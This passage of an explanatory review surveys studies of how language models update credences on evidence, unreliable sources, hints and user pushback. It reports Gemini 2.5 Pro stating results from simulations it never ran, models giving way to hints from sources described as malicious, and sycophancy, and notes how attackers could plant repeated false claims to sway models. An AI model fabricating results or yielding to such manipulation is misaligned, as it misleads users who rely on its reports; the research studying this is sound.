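Larger models were better at identifying the type of person they were dealing with, but their predicted ratings were mostly further from the Bayesian ones. Some distance was unavoidable, because the models were given only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. Overconfidence may explain much of the rest. If the Bayesian answer is spread across several ratings, a model that puts nearly all its probability on four stars can be further from it than a model that spreads its probability almost evenly. When the researchers told a model which type it had judged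 most likely, its predictions improved only in some cases.

### What reasoning and calculation add

The BayesBench models had to give their credences without working anything out first. Filbry and colleagues tested how much that matters. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six laboratory experiments. The prompt contained everything needed to calculate the credences, including the prior and the probabilities that govern each experiment's results. After every experiment, the model gave its credence in each class and chose the next experiment.

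To compare the model's credences q with the correct ones p, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the classes. It is 0 when the two agree, and it punishes a model heavily for ruling out something that is still possible. If a class deserves a credence of 0.3 and the model gives it 0.01, that class alone contributes 0.3 × log 30, or about 1.02. The researchers chose this measure because dismissing a live hypothesis too early seemed to them the worse mistake in science.

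Without extended reasoning, all five open models tested soon diverged from the right answer. By the end, they assigned the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The models reconstructed Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

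Reasoning also helped in a game of Twenty Questions about animals, where the likelihoods had to come from the model itself. Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of the protein task, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be estimated by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but it couldn't run a simulation. Instead, it either made rough approximations or reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it write and run Python code, it programmed the simulation properly and matched the Bayesian program almost exactly. How well it updated therefore depended on whether it could do the calculation it knew it needed.

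### Updating gets worse over long interactions

Many real conversations are long and state no probabilities. Sobotka and colleagues studied repeated games in which the opponent is one of two types. In one example, the first type plays move A with probability 0.28 and move B with probability 0.72, while the second plays them with probabilities 0.63 and 0.37. Each time the opponent plays B, the log-odds that it is the first type should rise by log(0.72/0.37), or 0.67, and each time it plays A, they should fall by 0.81. Each type's probabilities stay fixed throughout the game, so a move in round 12 should shift the log-odds as much as the same move in round 2.

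The researchers tracked two kinds of credence in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They asked the models directly, and they trained simple probes to read the opponent's type from the models' activations. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' answers, and in the early rounds their estimates also changed much more in line with Bayes' rule.

Both kinds of updating then got worse. By round 10, the coherence coefficient of the probed credences had fallen below half its starting value. In Llama, the slope began near 1 and later fell below it, so the model gave new moves less and less weight. In a poker game and a word game about a hidden impostor, the coefficient halved by the third turn. The prompts were short, so the models probably had not run out of space in their context windows.

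Part of the decline may come from the log-odds scale. At a credence of 0.92, an update of 0.67 raises it only to about 0.96, so a small error in reading the credence looks like a large error in updating. Such errors would lower the correlation, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why the slope falls. The activations suggest another cause, since the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from them and the middle moves were the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and the end and cheating in between.

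Newer models showed the same decline in their stated credences. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, than in GPT-5.4 mini, which did not.

As with the film ratings, the models didn't always use the information they had. If the three open models had always chosen the best reply to the opponent that the probes detected, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4 mini. Playing the best reply to its own stated belief would have helped it in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three.

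### A strong prior and mixed evidence

In most of the cases so far, the models started with no opinion. Agarwal and colleagues tested a case where GPT-4o already had a credence of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts that supported this hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its credence dropped to 0.51. They concluded that the model had ignored its prior and relied entirely on the prompt.

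Their own system combines the two explicitly. It asks the model n times before it sees the evidence and n times afterwards, counts the "true" answers as k₁ and k₂, and calculates

(1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

For example, if 30 of 30 answers are "true" before and 15 of 30 are "true" after, the credence is 46/62, or 0.74. Agarwal and colleagues report this credence for the explicit update.

Under the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, the credence should stay at 0.96, because 25 equally strong and independent facts on each side cancel out and give a likelihood ratio of 1. The formula gives 0.74 because it weights the answers before and after the evidence equally, which puts the result near the middle between a prior of nearly 1 and a reaction of about one half. GPT-4o's failure to reach 0.74 is therefore not in itself an error.

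Even that assumes the selection of facts carries no information. Suppose someone drew the 50 facts at random from everything known about the subject, and that 80% of them would be expected to support the hypothesis if it were true, compared with 50% if it were false. Each pair of one supporting and one contradicting fact then has a likelihood ratio of (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.64. Twenty-five such pairs would reduce the credence from 0.96 to below 0.001.

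The researchers had deliberately chosen an equal number of facts on each side, so on the evidence alone GPT-4o should have stayed near 0.96. Its drop to 0.51 still looks like an error, and a larger one than the comparison with 0.74 suggests. But the diagnostic used one hypothesis and one model from 2024, and nobody checked GPT-4o's estimate of each fact's strength.

### Why do the studies disagree?

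The results range from almost perfect updating to hardly any. The models Imran and colleagues tested updated too little, larger models in the coin task updated too much, and the models in the strategic games went from updating about the right amount to updating too little. No single bias, such as stubbornness or gullibility, fits all of these results.

The clearest difference is whether the model can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues isolated this factor by testing the same models on the same protein problems with reasoning on and off. Updating was nearly exact with reasoning on and clearly failed with it off. Most of the poor results elsewhere come from models that had to answer at once. These results still matter, because a model in an ordinary conversation rarely calculates a posterior for each thing it reads.

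The best results also come from a task that specifies every probability. They show that models can do the mathematics of updating, but tracking the truth requires estimating the probabilities as well. Someone who reads a news report, for example, has to judge how likely the report would be if the story were false, and no prompt provides that number. When models had to estimate the likelihoods themselves, as in Twenty Questions, reasoning helped but left larger errors than in the fully specified task.

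Results also depend on how models are scored. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the study measured the size of the errors, which can penalise more confident models, rather than a correlation. As the invented example about Austen shows, a model could easily pass on one measure and fail on the other. Samanta and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which models came close to the exact answer after enough coin flips. Based on their own coin results from models of a similar age, Samanta and colleagues think such agreement depends heavily on circumstances.

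Training after pretraining may also affect whether models update too much or too little. The models that overreacted to coin flips had been trained to follow instructions, while the ones Imran and colleagues tested had only been pretrained. Samanta and colleagues also cite evidence from OpenAI that this later training made GPT-4's confidence less accurate. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference in training is only a possible explanation. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

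### What if the model doubts the prompt?

All these tests assume that the model should take the evidence at face value, but a sensible reader often wouldn't, because a prompt may contain an exaggeration, a forgery or a researcher's invention. A model that suspects this should update less than the tester calculates, and it seems unfair to count its caution as an error.

This is a good objection to a careless use of Bayes' rule, but the rule itself can take doubt into account. What the model has observed is that the prompt reports some event, which is different from observing the event. Let a be the probability of the event if the claim is true and b its probability if the claim is false. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable, and q the probability that an unreliable source would make the same report regardless. The likelihood ratio of the report is then

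(r·a + (1 − r)·q) / (r·b + (1 − r)·q)

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the event itself is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If the model assigns a 50% probability to the source being unreliable, and q = 0.4, the ratio falls from 3 to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. A credence of 0.2 should then rise to 0.29 instead of 0.43. In log-odds, that is less than half the update a fully trusting reader would make. A tester who assumed full trust would record this as a serious failure, even though the model had followed Bayes' rule exactly.

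Doubt doesn't explain most of the failures, however. Imran and colleagues calculate the coherence coefficient using the model's own likelihoods, which should already reflect any suspicion about the speaker. Doubt also can't explain why larger models overreacted to coin flips, or why models gave incompatible forecasts in separate chats. In the protein task, Gemma 4 31B updated poorly without reasoning and almost exactly with it on the same problems. Distrust could explain the poor updates only if reasoning had removed it. The errors the model still made with reasoning were in the arithmetic.

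Samanta and colleagues also tested a case where models should doubt some of the evidence. In simulated conversations, patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on a diagnosis they had found for themselves. The model had to judge both the patient's style and how urgent the case was. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, yet their errors about urgency stayed roughly the same throughout. When the researchers added the model's own judgement of the patient's style to the question, several of the medium and large models judged urgency better. These models had detected a good reason to discount what the patient said, but mostly failed to apply it until the question included it.

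The objection applies more strongly to the test of mixed evidence, because GPT-4o may have made its own assumptions about where fifty conflicting facts came from. To tell reasonable doubt from a failure to use evidence, a tester needs to know how much the model should trust the source. This is easiest to determine when the prompt states how often the source is right.

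## Do models discount sources they are told are unreliable?

Suppose we ask a model a question with four options and tell it in the prompt that an independent predictor chose option D. We also tell it that the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. A model that accepts this description can calculate exactly how much weight to give the predictor's choice.

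If D is the right answer, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is right, the predictor makes a mistake with probability 1 − r and names D in a third of those cases, so it names D with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing r by this number gives a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r), and the log-odds of D should therefore change by

log(3r/(1 − r))

For a model that starts with a credence of 0.40 in D, the formula gives these results:

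| Predictor's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | New credence in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 57 | 4.04 | 0.97 |

With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than a blind guess, so its choice should change nothing. A predictor that is right only 5% of the time does much worse than guessing, so its choice of D is evidence against D. With two options, the formula becomes log(r/(1 − r)), which is zero at 50%. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* uses this formula in its 2026 version of a classic urn game to set an upper limit on how much any report can be worth, given the reporter's reliability.

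### Small models follow a source that is always wrong

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave such descriptions to Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, two small open models that reason in writing before they answer. They asked each model 200 exam questions, hundreds of times each. The predictor always named the same option for a given question, and only its stated accuracy changed. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of that option compared with asking the question without a hint.

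| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

As the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the change in a model's log-odds for the option it picked should grow by 5.89. It grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models even followed a predictor described as having 0% accuracy. They chose the named option about 49% of the time without a hint, but after reading that this predictor had picked it, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

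A test that used only good sources would have missed this in Qwen, which responded to 95% accurate sources almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Gemma gave bad sources too much weight and good ones too little. A few hundred samples per question are too few to measure the full size of very large shifts, which may explain part of the shortfall at the highest accuracies. It doesn't explain why the models moved towards an option when they should have moved away.

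The models could move away from an option when they were told it was wrong. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A model has to infer for itself that the answer is not X when the hint is that an unreliable predictor chose X, and on average these models didn't act on that inference.

The models discounted hints more when told that the source had bad intentions than when told that it had low accuracy, but still not enough. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of the suggested answer still rose by about 0.44 in both models. Nothing in this description makes the suggested answer more likely, although a liar who expects disbelief might occasionally name the right one. In some of the published reasoning texts, the model rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent,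 while in others it treated the suggestion as an instruction.

The researchers also placed hints inside a mock web page, with a warning that the page was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning reduced the professor's influence on Qwen from 3.67 to 1.71 and the influence of a dog's opinion from 2.01 to 0.99. In Gemma, both fell by about 1.5 but stayed well above zero. Warnings on finetuning documents similarly weakened the documents' effect without removing it.

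### A nearly constant pull

The dog came from the study's main experiment, in which Guo and colleagues added one sentence to each of 800 questions per model, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." The other sources were a professor and a friend, and the researchers also tested a third small model, SmolLM3 3B. They found that a simple rule describes the responses well:

new log-odds of the suggested answer = old log-odds + α + η

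Here α is the strength of the source, and η is how susceptible the model is to a hint towards that option on that question. For starting credences between 0.1 and 0.9, η averages roughly zero, so a hint shifts the log-odds by about the same amount whether the model found the option likely or unlikely before the hint. The probabilities of the other three options stay in the same proportion to each other.

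In Qwen, the dog's opinion added 2.40 to the log-odds on average, which would raise a credence of 0.10 to 0.55 and a credence of 0.50 to 0.92. The professor's opinion added 3.86, and the friend's added about as much as the dog's.

A Bayesian update on a source of fixed accuracy has this same form, so we can calculate how accurate a source would have to be to justify each response. Setting log(3r/(1 − r)) equal to 2.40 gives r = 0.79, so Qwen responded to the dog roughly as it should respond to a predictor that is right 79% of the time. The equivalent accuracy is 94% for the professor and 34% for the malicious actor, which is still above chance. The dog is a slightly unfair test, because a user who writes this sentence may be hinting at their own guess. The prompt that states a predictor's accuracy can't be read that way.

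If the dog's hint had a large effect on a model's answer to a question, the friend's hint usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The link with the malicious actor's hints was weaker, but still strong enough for an attacker to exploit. Guo and colleagues selected the 20% of Qwen's questions on which a friend's hints had worked best. On those questions, a malicious hint towards a wrong answer raised the rate of that answer by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for questions picked at random.

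Guo and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for following hints, which would explain why different sources shift a model's answers by similar amounts. Suppose each answer that matches the hint receives a reward R, while a penalty of weight β discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour. The best policy then adds R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer, regardless of how reliable the source is.

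They tried this on a tiny model trained from scratch, with R = 1 and β = 0.6, which gives a shift of 1.67. One source in this toy world was informative and the other was pure noise, but following either earned the same reward. Afterwards the model followed the noisy source too, though it still followed the informative one more. The final response does not equal R/β exactly, because training also changes the answers the model gives without any hint:

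final response = response before training + change in hinted answers − change in unhinted answers

The experiment shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, whose training records the researchers didn't have. They also chose which stage of the toy training to analyse partly because its curves resembled those of the real models.

All three real models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters. Estimating the shifts takes up to 500 reasoned answers per question, which was too expensive to repeat with larger models, so we don't know whether larger models follow the same rule.

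### Do larger models use a stated record?

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four larger models with extended reasoning switched off. The models were told that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular option, always a wrong one. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to that option.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | "A subject expert" |
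|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Claude and Gemma responded to the source's stated reliability, Gemma strongly. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B treated a source that is usually wrong almost the same as one that is usually right. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its answer, while Qwen gave it up in more than a quarter of cases. A score for resisting false hints would therefore rank these two models far apart, even though neither made much use of the information about the source.

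These figures are harder to compare with Bayes' rule than those for the small models. Many of the questions have ten options, so a source that is right 20% of the time beats chance and deserves a little weight. A model should switch only if the hint outweighs its confidence in its own answer, and Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure that confidence. They also did not measure how often models switched to the same option without a hint, so the smallest percentages may be noise.

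All four models followed the unnamed expert more often than the source with a stated 90% record. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the models got only 43% to 59% of the questions right without help. When the expert named the right option, accuracy across all models rose from about 49% to 85%. Kawada and Kellis (2026) prove in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that no rule for consulting a source can be optimal if it ignores the model's own competence. For example, copying a source that is right 70% of the time raises the accuracy of a model that is right half the time on its own, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time.

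Models made better use of a record when they could see the individual results. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two people forecast the river level every week. A log in the prompt showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models then gave more credence to the better forecaster's new forecasts. The difference ranged from 15.5 points out of 100 in Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 in Qwen3.5-27B.

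If both river levels are equally likely beforehand, the formula for coin flips gives rough benchmark credences of 0.86 (19/22) and 0.50 (11/22) for the two forecasts, a gap of 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was very close, at 37.8 points. But neither forecaster was worse than chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would reverse the advice of someone who is reliably wrong.

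Guan also tested how much the forecasters' records affected the models' trust in them on other subjects. When the forecasters gave their opinions on local events, such as whether goat pens were causing a summer fever, five of the six models trusted the better forecaster more, by 18 to 30 points. When the proposed cause was a spirit, the gap was at most 6 points. This is partly because most models gave spirits almost no credence to begin with, but four of the five still showed a smaller gap for spirits in a version of the village where people take spirits to exist. Applying a record only to related subjects is reasonable, since skill at forecasting rivers is little evidence of knowledge about spirits.

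### Three standards for using outside information

Outside such experiments, a model is rarely told how often a source is right and has to judge a website's reliability from its name. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) test this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a news site gave a certain figure, and ask for its answer again. The figure is the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 news sites vary in popularity and reliability, and the researchers measure reliability with a score that combines several existing ratings.

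The benchmark is based on three principles. A survey of 299 American chatbot users found broad support for all three, and most respondents said they would trust a model less if it violated them.

- **Source discernment:** a model should update more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. The researchers measure the rank correlation between the size of the update, |P₁ − P₂|, and the source's reliability, where P₁ and P₂ are the model's answers before and after the claim.
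- **Truth discernment:** a model should update more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth. For a true value T and a claim C, the possible improvement is |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, and the score is its rank correlation with the size of the update.
- **Correct defence:** a model whose first answer was right should keep it when someone presents a false claim. The score is the share of such cases in which it does.

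Suppose the true value is 40 and the model first answers 50. Adopting a claim of 40 would reduce its error by 10, while adopting a claim of 80 would increase its error by 30, so the model should move less in response to the second claim. But a model that always moves halfway towards a claim would move 5 for the true claim and 15 for the false one. When a model's first answers are fairly good, updating this indiscriminately gives a negative score for truth discernment. A score near zero is therefore poor, but better than the model would get by believing every claim equally.

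Ashkinaze and colleagues ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models. For both kinds of discernment, a score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance. The models not shown here scored within the ranges in the table.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
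| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.54 |

Newer and larger models generally did better on truth discernment and correct defence, although the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. Source discernment showed no such trend. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than its smaller version, but the gain disappeared with GPT-5. The researchers suggest that better reasoners can more often tell whether a figure is plausible, while judging a source requires knowledge of particular websites.

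A site's popularity (correlation of 0.07) influenced the models more than its reliability did (0.03), but both correlations are so small that the source hardly mattered. The models may have learned to use popularity as a proxy for reliability, since well-known outlets are often trustworthy.

The researchers also sorted every trial by its outcome:

| First answer | What the model did next | Share of trials |
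|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept its answer | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned its answer | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Kept its answer | 20.1% |

When a model was wrong and changed its answer, the change was slightly more likely to make the answer worse than better. About a fifth of the claims were true, so models had no need to resist some of the 28.3%. Outside information also helped less when models' first answers were less accurate, as measured by the ratio of good updates to bad ones across 65 combinations of model and dataset.

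### Misjudging a source or ignoring one's own judgement

A model can fail at source discernment because it lacks information about which sites are reliable, or because it has that information and doesn't use it. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before updating, and told them to update more for reliable sites. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' actual reliability scores, so the models had some information about the sites but often rated them inaccurately.

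Under this prompt, the size of the updates correlated at 0.089 with the sites' actual reliability but at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore followed their own judgement much better than the first correlation suggests, though still imperfectly, even when told to do so. The second correlation may be too high, because the models rated the sites after seeing the claim, and a model that found a figure absurd might have rated the site lower for that reason. The result still shows that the measure can detect discernment when it exists, which makes the near-zero scores under the plain prompt more convincing.

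Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking a model to check whether its first answer had been correct made it better at defending correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved the measures related to truth. Telling models to treat the problem as Bayesian updating helped them distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, but it also made them update too much in general, so they abandoned more correct answers.

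*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found a similar gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. The benchmark, whose full name is the Synthetic Media Literacy Test, consists of machine-written documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitates a type of source, such as Encyclopedia Britannica, Reddit, fan fiction or rambling text of unknown origin, and has a matching web address. Models were instructed to ignore untrustworthy documents.

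In the first task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model should have said that it didn't know. The second task added a trustworthy document with a slightly different answer. In the third, the model summarised both kinds of document and should have left out facts that appeared only in the untrustworthy one. The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy document was of unknown origin and the trustworthy one, if there was one, imitated Britannica.

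| Model | Only a bad source | Good and bad sources disagree | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 almost always chose Britannica over the anonymous text, but it repeated the anonymous text's figure every time it had no other source. It could rank the two sources, but it didn't treat the worse one as too unreliable to use. These models had explicit instructions not to offer such a figure, and the task gave credit only for abstaining. Without those conditions, a reader with no other evidence might reasonably offer it as a weak guess.

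All the models could identify the better sources when asked. In one summary, Gemini noted in its reasoning that a fan fiction page was not a factual source, but then gradually worked the page's invented grant programme into its draft and eventually named it. Reasoning models were generally better at resolving contradictions, but o3 did worse than GPT-4o on summaries. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

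### Is it reasonable to discount hearsay?

The objection that a model may have good reason to doubt its prompt also applies to Learn2Discern. The user says that a news site gave some figure but provides no link or quotation, so a careful model might give all such claims little weight, whichever site the user names.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether caution about hearsay was hiding good source discernment in two of their models. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In the other, they presented the claim as a search result. If caution had been hiding good discernment, the scores should have risen. GPT-4.1 mini's score went from 0.029 to 0.037 in the first version and 0.034 in the second, and GPT-5 mini's went from 0.023 to 0.014 and 0.002. None of these changes was statistically significant. Both models were small,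 and the test involved no real web search. With 2,000 trials per condition, it could have missed a slight improvement, but not a large one.

Nor does caution explain the pattern of updates. A model that doubts the user should update less on every source, but still update more on better ones. These models were also not especially cautious, since they gave up a correct answer in 28% of the cases where someone presented a false one.

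### Which sources do models prefer?

Models do show strong preferences between sources that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The tables described invented people, buildings and events, so the models had no prior knowledge to help them choose. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

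This seems to conflict with the near-zero source discernment in Learn2Discern, but the tasks differ in two ways. A government registry is easier to tell from a random username than a reliable news site is from an unreliable one. And with two sources side by side, a model only has to pick one, while in Learn2Discern it has to decide how far a single source should move it from its own answer. The SMeL Test also found that individual models did far better when they could compare a bad source with a good one.

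Models also give more weight to answers attributed to experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how friends, experts or other language models had answered a yes-or-no question. On reading comprehension questions, the models followed nine unanimous experts to a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine other language models. Friends had about as much influence as the language models. The advice was right only half the time, so following it brought no benefit on average. But nothing in the prompts revealed this, and agreement among nine experts would normally be strong evidence. The experiment therefore shows how much an unverified label can change a model's answers, but not that the models were wrong to respond to it.

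An outlet's name can also influence a model's choice of article more than the text does. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles about the same event. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the names of outlets they favoured. Instructing models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

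Some of these preferences are sensible. When the task was to pick a medical paper, the models chose the one labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time, but only 19% when the papers were about computer vision. Other preferences are hard to defend, since some models preferred sources with fewer followers and others preferred those with more. The researchers also warn that an impostor could exploit the models' trust in familiar names. Because a model can choose an article without believing it, these results are weaker evidence about credence than those of Schuster and colleagues.

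The preference for official sources was also easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one, even though the repetition added no independent evidence. Someone who can get the same false claim into a model's search results several times may therefore not need to attribute it to a credible source.

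## Can a model accept corrections without giving way to insistence?

A chatbot user who disagrees with an answer may object to it three or four times, and a model that tracks the truth has to judge how much each objection adds.

Suppose a user asks when the town museum closes on Sundays. The model says six o'clock, with a credence of 0.9, and the user replies, "That's wrong." The objection carries a little information, because people dispute wrong answers more often than right ones. If users dispute 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the objection has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the answer. The odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the credence falls to 0.75. The model should sound less sure, or check if it can, but six o'clock is still its best answer.

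If the user then says "No, that's wrong", the model's credence should hardly change. A mistaken user is about as likely to insist as a well-informed one, so each repetition, even the tenth, has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Now suppose the user had written, "That's wrong, I work there," which is testimony from someone who should know. If staff are 20 times likelier to dispute the closing time when it is wrong, the odds become 9 to 20 and the credence falls to 0.31. The model should now lean towards the user, while allowing for the chance that the user doesn't work there. A photograph of a notice on the door giving four o'clock would also be new evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 500, it would on its own reduce the credence to about 0.02. Unlike giving way to a tenth bare objection, responding to the notice makes the model's answer depend on the museum's actual hours.

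Tests of sycophancy, which is shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want or believe, often mix accepting a correction with giving way to insistence. *FIGS* (2026) describes this problem in SycEval, an earlier test that uses questions about mathematics and medicine. SycEval challenges each answer with a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification or a made-up citation, and each level includes the ones before it. Any change in correctness counts as sycophancy, even from wrong to right. SycEval reports the two directions separately, but a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge still raises its overall sycophancy score. The made-up citation is also a strange test of social pressure, because a model that can't look it up has some reason to give it weight, and a model that does so is being deceived rather than flattering the user.

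### Comparing the user's opinion with a stranger's

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose a way to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating without knowing the right answer. They use questions with real uncertainty, such as whether a negotiation will end in a deal, whether an action is moral, or whether people in a given country would accept it. For each question they do the following:

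1. They ask the model how likely the outcome is. This is its prior.
2. They ask how likely some further evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model's own numbers imply.
3. They ask the model directly for the probability of the outcome given the evidence. One version of the question mentions no opinion, one adds that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur, and one says "I believe" instead.

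A stranger's opinion may be worth something as evidence, and the user's opinion may be worth about as much. Atwell and colleagues therefore measure sycophancy by the extra shift that occurs when the opinion belongs to the user:

user effect = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the stranger's opinion

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect of the user's opinion | What the extra effect does to a credence of 0.50 |
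|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

All six models gave the user's opinion more weight than a stranger's, but by widely varying amounts. An ordinary sycophancy test, which compares answers with and without the user's opinion, would find a shift of 0.40 in GPT-4o mini. Most of that shift also appears when a stranger holds the opinion, so the model mainly defers to opinions in general. The smallest Llama model ignored the stranger and followed the user. The size of its user effect depends on the method, and asking each question five times with some randomness in the answers lowered it to 0.35.

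The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini was right to give the stranger's opinion any weight. Atwell and colleagues' second measure, the distance between the model's stated credence and the posterior its own numbers imply, doesn't show this either, because that posterior takes account only of the evidence. A model that gave a sensible opinion some weight would move away from the posterior and look less rational.

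On this second measure, mentioning the user's opinion changed the average error by only −0.03 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average combines opposite effects. Suppose the credence that follows from a model's own numbers is 0.67. If the model gives 0.75 without the user's opinion and 0.85 with it, its error grows. If it gives 0.55 and then 0.65, its error shrinks, even though its reasoning hasn't improved. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns, and they don't count the second as a benefit of sycophancy.

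They also finetuned the smallest Llama model on the 600 answers in which it had been most consistent with Bayes' rule. The user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model then treated users and strangers much more alike, but its total shift towards a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. This could be seen as a large reduction in sycophancy, judging by the user effect, or a modest reduction in credulity, judging by the total shift.

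### Repeated false claims

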